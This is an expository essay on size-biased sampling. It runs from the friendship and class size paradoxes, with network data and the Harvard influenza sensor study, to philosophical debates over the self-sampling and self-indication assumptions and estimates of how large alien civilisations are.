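Feld gave an example in which most people have more friends than their friends do on average. Four people stand in a ring, each friends with the two beside them. Two more people join, one befriending two of the four and the other befriending the remaining two. The four in the ring now have three friends each, and their friends have 2.67 on average. The two newcomers have two friends each, and their friends have three. So four of the six people have more friends than their friends do, even though the mean number of friends that friends have is above the mean degree (2.67), whether averaged over links (2.75) or over persons (2.78).

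People who have more friends than their friends do on average can form as large a majority as one likes. Suppose 100 people are all friends with each other, except for one pair who have fallen out. The other 98 people have 99 friends each, while their friends average 98.98. Only the two who fell out have fewer friends than their friends do on average. Hazra, den Hollander and Parvaneh (2025), in *The multi-level friendship paradox for sparse random graphs*, also note that people who exceed their friends' average can vastly outnumber the rest.

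Feld thought that such cases were rare and that there was no theoretical reason to expect them. Some evidence supports this view. Hazra and colleagues describe mathematical and numerical evidence that, in four standard types of large random network, at least half of the people do not have more friends than their friends do. Lee and Jo report a proof that, in a finite network with no closed circuits, people with fewer friends than their friends are at least as numerous as those with more.

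In real networks, the share of people who have fewer friends than their friends have on average can be above or below half. Lee compared a karate club of 34 people with 115 American college football teams, where a link means that two teams played each other. In the karate club, 29 members (85%) had fewer friends than their friends had on average. Only 50 football teams (43%) had fewer opponents than their opponents had on average. The teams had nearly equal numbers of opponents, with a mean of 10.66 over teams and 10.73 over links, so there was little size bias. The corresponding means for the karate club were 4.59 and 7.77.

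The largest test so far, covering Facebook's 721 million active users in May 2011, found a strong effect. Users had 190 friends on average, but counting each user once per friendship raises the average to 635. Lee and Jo report that 92.7% of users had fewer friends than the mean among their friends. A few extremely popular friends can raise that mean a lot, so the researchers also compared users with the median among their friends, and 83.6% still had fewer.

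Lerman (2024), in *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks*, calls the median version the "strong" friendship paradox and gives figures of 75% to 90% for six real networks. But comparisons with the median need care when many people have the same degree. In Lee's version, 84% of the football teams are below their opponents, but a team counts as below unless at least half of its opponents have strictly fewer opponents than it does. If all the teams had the same number of opponents, the figure would be 100%.

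In Marketville, 74% of the girls had fewer than 3.4 friends, the mean over links, but only 55% had fewer friends than their own friends had on average. Girls may have chosen friends about as popular as themselves, which would explain part of the difference. Chance probably explains another part, since a girl with only one or two friends can easily have unpopular ones.

Feld suggested that people who compare themselves with their friends will feel inadequate. Lee and Jo describe a 2021 survey of about 85,500 Facebook users that gives this only limited support. In the survey, 79% of users had fewer friends than their friends did on average, and 47% wanted more friends, while only 9% wanted fewer. But the desire for more friends was stronger among users who already had more. It kept rising even above 3,500 friends, where nobody had fewer friends than their friends' average, so unfavourable comparisons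 can't explain why those users wanted more.

### Separate cliques

Class sizes and friendships behave differently when people form separate groups. Suppose two people are friends only with each other, and four other people are all friends with one another but with nobody else. Each person in the pair has one friend and each of the four has three, so everyone has the same number of friends as each of their friends does. If we take the mean number of friends that each person's friends have and average it over all six people, we get 14/6, or 2.33, which is also the mean number of friends per person.

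The class size paradox still holds for the two cliques. The group average is (2 + 4)/2, or 3, and the member average is (2 × 2 + 4 × 4)/6, or 3.33. The mean over links also exceeds the mean degree, since it is (2 × 1 + 12 × 3)/14, or 2.71. The three ways of drawing a clique explain these numbers:

| What the researcher draws | Chance of getting the clique of four | Average size of the clique drawn |
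|---|---|---|
| A clique | 1/2 | 3 |
| A person | 2/3 | 3.33 |
| An entry on a friend list | 6/7 | 3.71 |

Everyone in a clique is friends with all the other members, so each person has one friend fewer than the clique has members. The mean degree of 2.33 is therefore the member average of 3.33 minus one, and it already includes the size bias of the class size paradox. Drawing an entry from the friend lists adds a second round of size bias, because a clique of $n$ people has $n(n-1)$ entries. This raises the average clique size from 3.33 to 3.71 and the average number of friends from 2.33 to 2.71.

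Lee and Jo attribute this kind of example to Lattanzi and Singer, and note that few real social networks consist of separate cliques. Classes are closer to that structure. The class size paradox compares a student's class with the average class, so a student won't discover it by asking classmates, who are all in the same class. Similarly, residents of a country won't learn whether other countries are smaller by asking compatriots about their own country's population.

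### Traits other than popularity

Friends can also be unrepresentative in other ways. Let $x_i$ be any trait of person $i$, such as income or the number of books they read last year. A person with $d_i$ friends appears on $d_i$ lists, so the mean of the trait over links is

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i x_i}{\sum_i d_i}=\bar{x}+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(d,x)}{\mu}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the trait with each person counted once, and $\operatorname{cov}(d,x)$ is the covariance of degree and trait, which is the mean of $d_i x_i$ minus $\mu\bar{x}$. If people with more friends tend to have more of the trait, the covariance is positive and friends have more of it on average than people do. Eom and Jo named this the generalised friendship paradox in 2014. If the trait is the number of friends, the covariance is the variance of the degrees and the formula is Feld's. The formula also applies to countries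 if we replace the number of friends with the number of inhabitants, so a trait that is positively correlated with population has a higher average over individuals than over countries.

Eom and Jo tested it on about 243,000 researchers who published in the Physical Review journals. On average, the researchers' collaborators had more publications and citations than the researchers did.

A rare trait can look common if popular people have it, which Lerman calls the "majority illusion". In Lerman's example from the karate club, eight of the 34 members have some trait. Of the 26 members without it, 24 see it in at least half of their friends.

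Most people can fall below their friends' average even when their friends are representative, and this is easy to mistake for the generalised paradox. According to Lee and Jo, 88% of the users in a sample of Twitter data from 2009 posted less than the accounts they followed did on average. This alone doesn't show that active users are over-represented among the accounts people follow. Suppose that one person in ten writes ten posts and the others write none, and that posting is unrelated to how many friends people have. Someone with 50 friends will see an average of about one post per friend, so about 90% of people will post less than their friends do on average. Lerman notes more generally that an average of many draws from a skewed distribution is usually larger than a single draw.

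Researchers can check for this by randomly shuffling the trait among the people in the network, which removes any connection with degree. One study did so for happiness on Twitter, measured from the language of users' posts. About 59% of users were less happy than the average of their friends, compared with about 50% after shuffling.

For most traits, the direction of the bias depends on the data. Loneliness, defined as one over a person's number of friends, is an exception. In *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science*, Higham, Hrobat and Tudisco (2025) prove that people are on average at least as lonely as their friends in every connected network. For the mean over links, a person with $d$ friends appears on $d$ lists and contributes $1/d$ each time, for a total of 1. The sum over all $N$ people is therefore $N$. Dividing it by the $N\mu$ entries gives $1/\mu$, which is never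 more than the average of $1/d$ over people. For the eight Marketville girls, the average loneliness is 0.52 and the mean over links is 0.40. The mean over persons is also 0.40, and Higham and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the average loneliness either.

For other traits, one of the two means can be above the population average while the other is below it. Higham and colleagues use a network in which three people are all friends with each other and one of them is also friends with a fourth person, who knows nobody else. Suppose the fourth person read one book last year, their one friend read two, and the other two people read six each. The average person read 3.75 books. The mean over links is 3.88, so friends seem to read more, but the mean over persons is 3.58, so they seem to read less.

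The reason is that each friend adds one divided by that friend's own number of friends to a person's weight in the mean over persons, rather than adding one. Being someone's only friend therefore counts for more than being one of many. Lee and Jo mention a study of Facebook networks at 100 American institutions in which the trait was the share of a user's friends who were the same gender as the user. In nine of the networks, the mean over links was above the average for all users, but the mean over persons was not.

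### Detecting influenza early

Epidemiologists can use the size bias in friends. People at the centre of a social network are, on average, fewer steps away from everyone else, so a contagious disease tends to reach them sooner. Mapping a whole network to find these people is expensive and often impossible. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, proposed asking random people to name friends and then monitoring those friends.

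They tried this at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. They recruited 319 students at random from 6,650 undergraduates, and 425 students whom at least one of the random group had named as a friend. Each participant could name up to three friends. From 1 September to 31 December, the researchers tracked both groups' diagnoses at the university's health service. From 23 October, they also surveyed the students about their symptoms twice a week.

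By the end of the year, medical staff had diagnosed influenza in 8% of the students. Christakis and Fowler fitted an epidemic curve to each group's cases and found that the friends' curve was 13.9 days ahead (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6 days). Someone analysing the data as it came in would first have found a statistically significant lead on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak in diagnoses.

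The students also rated their own popularity on an eight-item scale, but this did not predict earlier diagnoses, whereas the number of students who named them as a friend did. Each additional student who named someone was associated with a diagnosis curve 5.7 days earlier.

The size of the lead is uncertain. Only about 60 students had a diagnosis, and repeating a significance test every day makes a false alarm more likely. By the students' own reports, 32% had influenza, and the lead was just 3.2 days. Christakis and Fowler write that these reports gave a significant signal 83 days before the peak, but they estimated that the peak fell on day 122, the last day of the study, so self-reported cases may not have peaked by then.

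The friends weren't a random sample of entries on friend lists, either. The researchers asked for friends who "would like to participate", and such people might also be quicker to see a doctor. They would then be diagnosed earlier but not infected earlier, which could partly explain why the lead was longer for diagnoses than for self-reports.

Christakis and Fowler expected the lead to vary with the disease and the network, and later simulations support this. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compares random people, their friends and the best-connected people as sensors in three networks. The best-connected people gave the earliest and most accurate warning of diseases that spread slowly, but they could be misleading if the disease spread quickly or the network consisted of distinct communities. Lee and Jo describe a simulated epidemic among three million bus passengers in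 Singapore, in which random contacts of random passengers caught the disease earlier than the passengers themselves. The contacts had met 442 people on average, and the random passengers 239. Monitoring the passengers with the most contacts gave an even earlier warning, but finding them required the whole city's travel records.

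## Whether to treat oneself as a randomly drawn observer

When a researcher surveys students about class sizes, the method of choosing students determines how likely each class is to appear in the answers. Someone who wants to learn about other civilisations from the size of their own has no such method to consult, because nobody chose them from a list of the universe's inhabitants. To use the size-biased distribution, they need a rule for how probable it is that they are one observer rather than another, and a reason to accept it.

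The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Anthropic Bias* appeared in 2002, named the two main assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the actual observers in your reference class. Philosophers disagree about which observers this class should include. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers, which makes your own existence evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

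### Why assume a random draw?

"Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption", a chapter of Bostrom's book, begins with a dungeon of 100 cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but can't see the colour of their own cell. Under the self-sampling assumption, each prisoner has a 90% chance of being in a blue cell.

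If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win. Bostrom doesn't think this settles the matter, because a rule that listed the correct colour for each prisoner by name would do even better, yet no prisoner has the information to find that rule. A better argument uses betting odds. All the prisoners have the same information, so they should all assign the same probability to blue, and any probability other than 90% would let a bookmaker make a certain profit from them as a group. If they thought the two colours equally likely, each would regard an even bet of £1 on red as fair, and together they would lose £90 and win £10.

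The 90% describes what the prisoners know, so it requires only that they have no evidence about which kind of cell they are in. It holds whether a lottery assigned them to their cells, they have lived there since birth, or the laws of nature dictate who is where.

The philosopher John Leslie extended this kind of reasoning to people who live at different times. In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, three people each receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 people each receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone does so, 5,000 people win and three lose.

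In another version, the planners rear three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. If you learn that you are female, you should conclude that the large batch is almost certainly the female one. Leslie argues that your sex is evidence about the batches' sizes even though your genes would make you female whichever batch was larger, because if everyone bet that the large batch was of their own sex, 5,000 of the 5,003 would be right.

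Bostrom also argues for SSA from cosmology. In a large enough universe, every possible observation occurs somewhere. Black holes, for example, emit radiation at random, so they have a tiny chance of emitting a human brain in any given state. If two theories both imply that somebody makes the observation we made, we can't use the fact that somebody made it to choose between them. Yet cosmologists do test such theories, and SSA explains how. If a theory implies that nearly all observers see something different from what we see, then our observation is very unlikely under that theory, so cosmologists can reject it.

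### Two groups, or one of two

Suppose the only people who exist are in two groups, one of 10 and one of 1,000. Under SSA, your chance of being in the larger group is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. SIA gives the same answer, because there is only one hypothesis about who exists and so nothing to reweight. The size-biased distribution also gives this answer. Each size makes up half of the groups and the mean group size is 505, so the larger group's share of people is $\frac12\times 1{,}000/505$.

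Now suppose that a fair coin decides which of the two groups exists. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, calls this "God's Coin Toss". If there are no other observers, you would be in whichever group God created, so under SSA you have learnt nothing about the coin and the chance that your group has 1,000 members is 1/2. Under SIA, you weight each outcome by its number of observers:

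$$\frac{\frac12\times 1{,}000}{\frac12\times 1{,}000+\frac12\times 10}=\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}010}.$$

SIA gives 1,000/1,010 in both cases, but only the first is the class-size effect. If a department tosses a coin to decide whether to run a seminar for 10 students or a lecture for 1,000, a researcher who asks one student from whichever course runs will hear "1,000" half the time. The lecture's size doesn't make the researcher more likely to sample it, because the two classes never run together. SIA adds the separate claim that you were more likely to exist if more people did.

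Olum, who defends SIA, explains this claim with a large pool of volunteers. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to pick 10 or 1,000 of them at random. A volunteer who is picked should be 99% confident that the number was 1,000, since being picked was 100 times as likely in that case. But a volunteer who had been promised a place either way would learn nothing about the toss from getting one. Existing is like winning a place at random under SIA and like having a guaranteed place under SSA. Olum prefers the first comparison because every participant can reason that way, whereas at most ten people could have been guaranteed a place whichever way the coin landed.

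Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, draws the same distinction with wolves. If a forest contains one pack, equally likely to have 5 or 10 members, and someone will show you a wolf in either case, seeing it gives you no evidence about the pack's size. If the forest contains a pack of 5 and a pack of 10, a randomly spotted wolf has a two in three chance of belonging to the larger one. Burock calls the first case "conditional sampling" and the second "cross-population sampling", and argues that SIA wrongly applies the formula for the second to the first.

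Even when both groups exist, the weighting by size depends on drawing members directly. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, considers a prison with a block of two cells and a block of six. A prisoner who doesn't know their block has a 6/8 chance of being in the larger one. But if a warden picks a block at random and then a prisoner within it, that prisoner has a 1/2 chance of being from the larger block. Garisto points out that the first prisoner's weighting follows from SSA alone, so accepting it doesn't require accepting SIA.

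### Adding outside observers

The two rules come closer together if other observers exist. Suppose there are $k$ outsiders however the coin lands, they are in your reference class, and you know that you aren't one of them. Under SSA, the chance of being in the coin's group and not among the outsiders is $1{,}000/(1{,}000+k)$ if the group has 1,000 members and $10/(10+k)$ if it has 10. As the coin is fair, dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of the large group:

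$$\frac{1{,}000/(1{,}000+k)}{10/(10+k)}=\frac{100\,(10+k)}{1{,}000+k}.$$

With no outsiders the odds are even. As $k$ grows, they approach 100 to 1, which is SIA's answer for every $k$.

| Outside observers | Chance under SSA that your group has 1,000 members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.0% |

With a million outsiders, either group is a tiny share of the population, but the large group's share is about 100 times the small group's. Repeating the coin toss has a similar effect. If God tosses the coin many times and creates a separate group each time, groups of both sizes will almost certainly exist, so the problem becomes an ordinary case of size bias.

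Olum considers it a fault of SSA that your conclusion about your own group depends on whether strangers live in places that can never affect you. That conclusion can even depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so if the coin toss is such an event, both groups exist and the probability under SSA rises from 1/2 to 1,000/1,010. SSA also leads to a strange jump in probability. Suppose that tails creates ten billion people and heads creates $N$. Before you learn anything else, the probability of heads under SSA is 1/2 for every $N$ down to 1, but zero when $N$ is zero. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly to zero as $N$ does.

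SIA has its own problem, which Bostrom calls the "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally well supported theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Olum is willing to accept this if the theories were equally plausible before anyone counted observers, but suggests that a theory's starting probability might need to be lower in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes.

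Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, considers both rules presumptuous because they can produce extreme confidence about distant places nobody has observed. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends SIA by arguing that anyone who rejects it must accept a well-known argument that humanity will probably die out early, and some even stranger conclusions.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

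Bostrom uses a variation on the coin toss to show that the reference class must have limits. God puts a man in Room 1 however the coin lands, and you find that you are that man. In one version, God also puts a second man in Room 2 if the coin lands heads. SSA then lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because on heads you might have been the man in Room 2. In the other version, God puts a rock in Room 2 instead of a second man. The probability should then stay at 1/2, because a rock cannot wonder which room it is in.

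Rocks, plants and bacteria are therefore outside the reference class, but Bostrom does not yet settle borderline cases such as chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who have never heard of the experiment and superintelligent computers.

Sometimes the answer depends on these cases. Olum imagines a fair coin toss that creates ten humans on heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees are in the reference class, SSA makes heads about 99% likely, because on tails you would probably have been a chimpanzee. If they are not, the probability is 1/2. So under SSA you need to know something about chimpanzees' minds, even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee. Under SIA the probability is 1/2 either way. Including the chimpanzees makes tails 100 times as likely as heads to begin with, but finding that you are human brings the odds back to even.

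When all the groups exist, the weight you give each one depends on how many of its members you might be. If the dungeon had polar bears in ten of its blue cells, a human prisoner would leave them out and put the chance of a blue cell at 80/90, whether or not bears are observers. If the group of 10 humans and the group of 10 humans with 990 chimpanzees both existed, a human would be equally likely to be in either. A large civilisation also gains no weight from members who know things that you don't, such as that their civilisation is large.

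Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, define the ideal reference class as the set of all observers with identical information. When these observers do an experiment, they split into groups that see different results, and the probability of each result is the share of them who see it.

The physicist Lee Smolin objects in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that assuming we are typical means nothing until someone names the set we are meant to be typical of, since we are typical of some sets and not of others. Simpson replies that we can use several classes at once. Simpson was born at about 56° north, and could count the people born further south within Scotland, Britain, Europe or the world. Each count gives a reasonable estimate of how many people in that class were born further north, provided nobody chose the boundary because it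 lies close to the birthplace. The estimates differ, but they describe different populations. This is a good answer for that kind of question, but it doesn't help with the chimpanzees, where two reference classes give different answers to a single question about a coin.

### From a letter to other planets

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson argues in four steps that we should treat ourselves as typical of a class that includes the inhabitants of other planets.

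1. Compare your own characteristics, such as your blood type and hair colour, with those of the world's population. You will find that you mostly fall into the common categories. This is why someone who doesn't know their blood type can put the chance of AB negative at less than 1%.
2. Suppose that you have amnesia and can't remember where you were born. You should weight each country by its number of births, for which its population is a rough substitute.
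3. Suppose that humans have colonised other planets. These are just more distant countries, so you should weight them by population too.
4. Suppose that the people on those planets evolved there independently. The final arrangement is the same, so the weighting should be the same.

The first step is a check any reader can do, and most who do it will get the result Simpson expects, because most people are in common categories. This shows that assuming they are typical is a good guide for most people, but it can't show that they were drawn at random.

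Simpson supports the second step by arguing that any other weighting would favour some nationalities and would change when countries split or merge. For example, if all 233 states in Simpson's ranking had equal weight, an amnesiac's chance of being from Slovakia would be 0.43%. If Slovakia then split into two countries, the chance of being from that territory would rise to 0.85%, although nobody had moved.

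In the fourth step, the populations no longer share an origin, so an amnesiac who remembers being human can rule out any planet without humans. In Leslie's example of the two batches, someone who knows she is female can still infer that the large batch is probably female, as long as her sex carries no information about the size of her batch. In the same way, someone who knew that one planet had 10 inhabitants and another had 1,000, but not which of them was the human one, could infer that humans were probably the 1,000. But in all these examples, the person knows how large the groups are and not which one is theirs, whereas we know the size of our own civilisation and nothing about the others.

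Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* offers a simpler comparison. You receive a letter inviting you to take part in an experiment with thousands of other people. The organisers will put you in a group of either 10 or 1,000, with as many small groups as large ones. You should expect to be in a large group. If you turn out to be in a small one, you should wonder whether the organisers assigned people by chance and described the experiment correctly.

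Here the organisers assign participants to groups by lottery, which nobody does for civilisations, but the answer hardly depends on the method. With equal numbers of the two kinds of group, 1,000 out of every 1,010 participants must end up in large ones. If all participants give themselves the same probability of being in a large group, only 1,000/1,010 matches that proportion. The comparison with civilisations therefore relies on treating everyone's position as alike before anyone learns their group's size, rather than on the lottery.

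### Being neutral about two medians

Simpson argues that you have to assume something, because you can't be neutral about both your group and yourself. Being neutral about your group means thinking it equally likely to be smaller or larger than the median group, while being neutral about yourself means thinking your group equally likely to be smaller or larger than the median individual's group. If both were true, your group would have a 50% chance of being below the lower of the two medians and a 50% chance of being above the higher one, leaving no chance of it being in between.

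The country populations in *Apocalypse Now?*, where the medians are Slovakia and Pakistan, show what goes wrong. In this table, the two median countries count as part of the middle range:

| What is equally likely | Smaller than Slovakia | From Slovakia to Pakistan | Larger than Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Each person | under 2% | about 50% | just under 50% |
| Both neutralities at once | 50% | 0% | 50% |

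The last row is absurd, since about half of humanity and nearly half of all countries are in the middle range. The first two rows are each consistent. Someone who gives every country the same probability is neutral about the group and accepts that their country is very probably smaller than the median individual's. Someone who gives every person the same probability is neutral about the individual and accepts that their country is very probably larger than the median country. Simpson's argument shows that nobody can be neutral in both ways, but it doesn't show which neutrality to give up. To choose the second row, Simpson needs the argument about countries that split, or Bostrom's about prisoners with the same information.

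### An urn where none exists

Statisticians have objected that this kind of model assumes a random draw that never took place. A survey's statistical model describes an actual sampling procedure, but no such procedure selected us. Even if we imagine one, it is unclear why it should draw conscious beings rather than molecules, cells, families or whole societies.

The answer depends on which unit we draw. If one group has 10 people and another has 1,000, we have a 99% chance of picking the larger group by drawing a person at random, but a 50% chance by drawing a group. If we drew cells, a civilisation of elephant-sized beings would be more likely to be picked than an equally populous civilisation of mouse-sized ones.

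Bostrom's dungeon answers the first part of the objection. A prisoner who has always lived in the same cell can still use the proportions of blue and red cells, so a probability can make sense even if nobody was drawn from an urn. The example of the rock answers part of the second. A cell in someone's body can't be uncertain about which body it is in, or make a bet. But this doesn't rule out societies, because the person doing the reasoning could still imagine drawing a society first and then one of its members, as Garisto's warden does with the cellblocks.

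Burock instead attacks the argument by removing the observers. Suppose there are two groups of green balls, one of three and one of 5,000, and you have a ball from one of them but don't know which. It seems far more likely to have come from the larger group, and the natural probability is 5,000/5,003, the same as in Leslie's emerald experiment. So the intuition that you probably belong to the larger group is the ordinary size bias of Rao's weighted distributions and isn't specific to observers.

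The balls also show how much depends on the method of selection. Burock describes two boxes, one with a single marble and the other with 100. If someone picks a box at random and takes a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to have come from either box. If they pool the marbles and draw one at random, it has a 100/101 chance of having come from the fuller box. For the green balls, as for observers, nobody has said which method applies. Burock argues that SSA fills this gap by treating you as something that could have been a different observer, which comes close to the idea of a soul that might have been in another body. Burock adds that random sampling requires independence, and one's own self is perhaps the least independent sample possible.

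This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the draw literally. It has less force against Bostrom's version, in which the probabilities describe ignorance and the prisoners need not have been able to swap places. Someone chose the ball by some method, and learning the method could change the answer, but the prisoners in the dungeon may have nothing further to learn. They would then have only the symmetry of their information to rely on, which is a weaker basis than a known sampling procedure.

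### Are we typical?

*Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) objects that no data support the assumption that we are typical observers, and that data show we are atypical of some classes we belong to. For example, humans aren't typical of compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kilograms.

Their main example compares two theories about life in the solar system. One predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber humans, because Jupiter is so much larger than the Earth. The other predicts no such beings. With $H$ humans and $J$ Jovians, someone who reasons as if drawn at random from both groups would multiply the first theory's probability by $H/(H+J)$. If there were 1,000 Jovians for every human, this would reduce the odds of the first theory against the second by a factor of 1,001 before anyone had looked at Jupiter.

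Hartle and Srednicki call this the "selection fallacy". The factor would be right if someone had picked one intelligent being at random from the solar system and found a human, but nobody did. They also note that they are both human, and that squaring the factor for that reason would plainly be wrong.

The Jovian example is a version of the coin toss, since only one of the theories can be true. It therefore tests how SSA compares hypotheses with different numbers of observers, not the class-size effect. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) notes that SIA removes the preference for an empty Jupiter. SIA multiplies the first theory's probability by $H+J$ and the second's by $H$, which cancels SSA's penalty on the first theory. SIA still doesn't settle who counts as an observer. If we knew that Jovians existed, the example would be much less persuasive. Someone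 who knew only that they were an intelligent being in the solar system would do well to bet on being a Jovian.

In *Typicality Defended* (2007), Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that no physical process selected us, but thinks we may calculate as if one had. In Page's example, one region of the universe contains an observer who sees result A, and each of 999 other regions contains an observer who sees result B. The probability that someone sees A is 1, and so is the probability that someone sees B. These add up to 2 because both can happen. But any one observer sees either A or B, so the probabilities of what you will see must add up to 1. If all the regions count equally, the probabilities are 0.001 for A and 0.999 for B.

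Hartle and Srednicki disagree with Page about how to describe the evidence. They describe it as the fact that our data exist somewhere, while he describes it as the fact that we observe them. In one of Hartle and Srednicki's models, the universe goes through several cycles, each of them red or blue, and each cycle contains observers with probability $p$. They calculate the probability of our seeing red as the probability that at least one red cycle contains observers. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) points out that this can't be the probability that *we* see red. With three red cycles, three blue ones and $p=1/2$, the formula gives 7/8 for red and, by symmetry, 7/8 for blue, which sum to more than 1.

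Defenders of typicality also argue that science depends on it. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of giving a misleading result. If 100 laboratories perform it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them gets that result, so the fact that some laboratory got it is hardly evidence of anything. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) remarks that, on Hartle and Srednicki's approach, building a second laboratory would make the experiments in both less conclusive.

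This is less damaging than it sounds, because Hartle and Srednicki count everything humanity knows as data, which is enough to identify our own laboratory unless the universe is so large that it contains exact copies of us. Page accepts that the two approaches agree for ordinary experiments, where only one set of data occurs. But in a universe with copies of us, some rule like Page's seems necessary for observations to count for or against a theory. That is a strong reason to treat ourselves as typical of observers with our own evidence, but a weaker one to treat ourselves as typical of a class that includes every inhabitant of every planet.

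### Drawing civilisations instead of people

In *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin proposed a "principle of mediocrity", under which we treat our civilisation as randomly picked, rather than ourselves as individuals. This removes the size bias. If half of all civilisations have 10 members and half have 1,000, ours has an even chance of being large, and we have no reason to expect it to be larger than the median civilisation.

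Olum replies that equal weights are clearly wrong for arbitrary groupings. Dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, but we aren't surprised to live in a large galaxy, because large galaxies have most of the stars. Olum concedes that a civilisation isn't an arbitrary grouping, because its members work together to observe the universe and discuss what their observations mean. But the groups in the letter experiment could also meet and discuss their situation, and the members of a group of ten should still be surprised to find that there are so few of them.

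Betting doesn't settle whether to count individuals or groups. If each participant in the experiment bets £1 on being in a large group, 1,000 out of every 1,010 win. If each group places a single £1 bet, only half of the groups win. Which result matters depends on whether one wants as many people or as many groups as possible to be right. Weighting civilisations equally therefore makes sense for a rule that each civilisation applies once. But when the question is where an individual is likely to be, equal weights imply that you were 100 times as likely to be any given member of a group of 10 as any given member of a group of 1,000, and it is hard to see why.

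In a longer paper, also called *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, Vilenkin says one could weight each civilisation by its lifetime or its number of individuals instead of weighting them all equally, and he concentrates on predictions that don't depend on the choice. By 2007 Garriga and Vilenkin were calculating probabilities from numbers of observers.

### When the other groups are unknown

Even someone who accepts SSA can't go directly from the class-size effect to a conclusion about other civilisations. Lacki points out that if we knew how many civilisations there were of each size, we could work out where most observers live simply by counting. But we know hardly anything about that distribution, so we have to compare theories about it, only one of which can be true, and this raises the same problem as the coin toss.

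Suppose there are two groups. Yours has 1,000 members, and the other is equally likely to have 10 or 100,000. If the other has 10, 99% of all observers are in a group of 1,000. If it has 100,000, only 1% are. Under SSA, learning that your group has 1,000 members makes it 99% likely that the other group is the small one. Under SIA, the hypothesis with 100,000 starts with 100 times as much weight, because it has 100 times as many observers. Both hypotheses contain 1,000 observers in your position, so learning your group's size leaves the probability that the other group is small at 50%.

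Lacki rejects SSA's answer to this kind of question because, if a theory loses probability in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it contains, the most successful theory will be that you are the only conscious being in the world. Lacki concludes that we can't use observations of ourselves to draw conclusions about other civilisations in this way, though an outsider who drew a member of a civilisation at random could use the same calculation.

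SSA and SIA agree again if the competing theories contain equal numbers of observers. Suppose that 101,000 observers form 101 groups of 1,000 under one theory, and one group of 1,000 and one of 100,000 under another. Everyone is in a group of 1,000 under the first theory, but only one observer in 101 is under the second. If the theories were equally likely beforehand, someone in a group of 1,000 should therefore favour the first by 101 to 1 under either rule. Simpson compares theories this way, keeping the total number of observers fixed and varying the number of groups.

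## Estimating the population of a typical civilisation

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that humanity probably has a larger population than the median intelligent species. If we may treat ourselves as drawn at random from all observers, he was right about the direction, but "probably" could mean little more than an even chance. At least half of all observers live in a civilisation at least as large as the median one, and we cannot conclude anything stronger without knowing how much civilisations differ in size. We can look up how much countries differ, but for civilisations we have to decide which measure of size to use and then assume a spread.

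### Alive now or ever born

A civilisation's size can mean the number of people alive at one time or the number ever born. For humanity, these were about 7 billion and 100 billion when Simpson wrote in 2016. The 100 billion covers only births so far, while the full total includes everyone yet to be born. Birth order offers some evidence about how many more people there will be, but we can look up only the number alive.

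Simpson connects them with a formula. If a civilisation has a mean population of $x$ over a history of $L$ years, its members live $xL$ years between them. If the average life lasts $R$ years, the number of people ever born is

$$N=\frac{xL}{R}.$$

Suppose that three kinds of civilisation arise equally often, and that the average life lasts 50 years in all of them:

| Mean population | Longevity | People ever born | Share of civilisations existing at one time | Share of all observers |
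|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 years | 20 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 100,000 years | 2 billion | 98% | about 50% |
| 100 million | 1,000 years | 2 billion | 1% | about 50% |

Civilisations with a population of 100 million make up a third of all civilisations that ever arise, but 1% of those that exist at any one time, and they contain half of all observers. What counts as "the typical civilisation" therefore depends on whether we count all civilisations that ever arise or only those that exist now.

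Going from the fourth column to the fifth, the share of both small kinds roughly halves, while the share of the large kind rises about fiftyfold. The large kind gains 100 times as much as the small ones, which is the ratio of the populations. Longevity makes no difference to this step. In general, if $p(c)$ is the share of all civilisations that are of kind $c$, then

$$p_{\text{now}}(c)\propto L\,p(c),\qquad p_{\text{observers}}(c)\propto \frac{xL}{R}\,p(c),$$

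and dividing one by the other gives

$$p_{\text{observers}}(c)\propto\frac{x}{R}\,p_{\text{now}}(c).$$

Simpson calls this the central result of *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*. The $L$ cancels because a long-lived civilisation is more likely to be around today and also produces more observers, by the same factor. The formula therefore gives us no reason to expect our civilisation to outlast its neighbours, unless longevity is correlated with population or lifespan.

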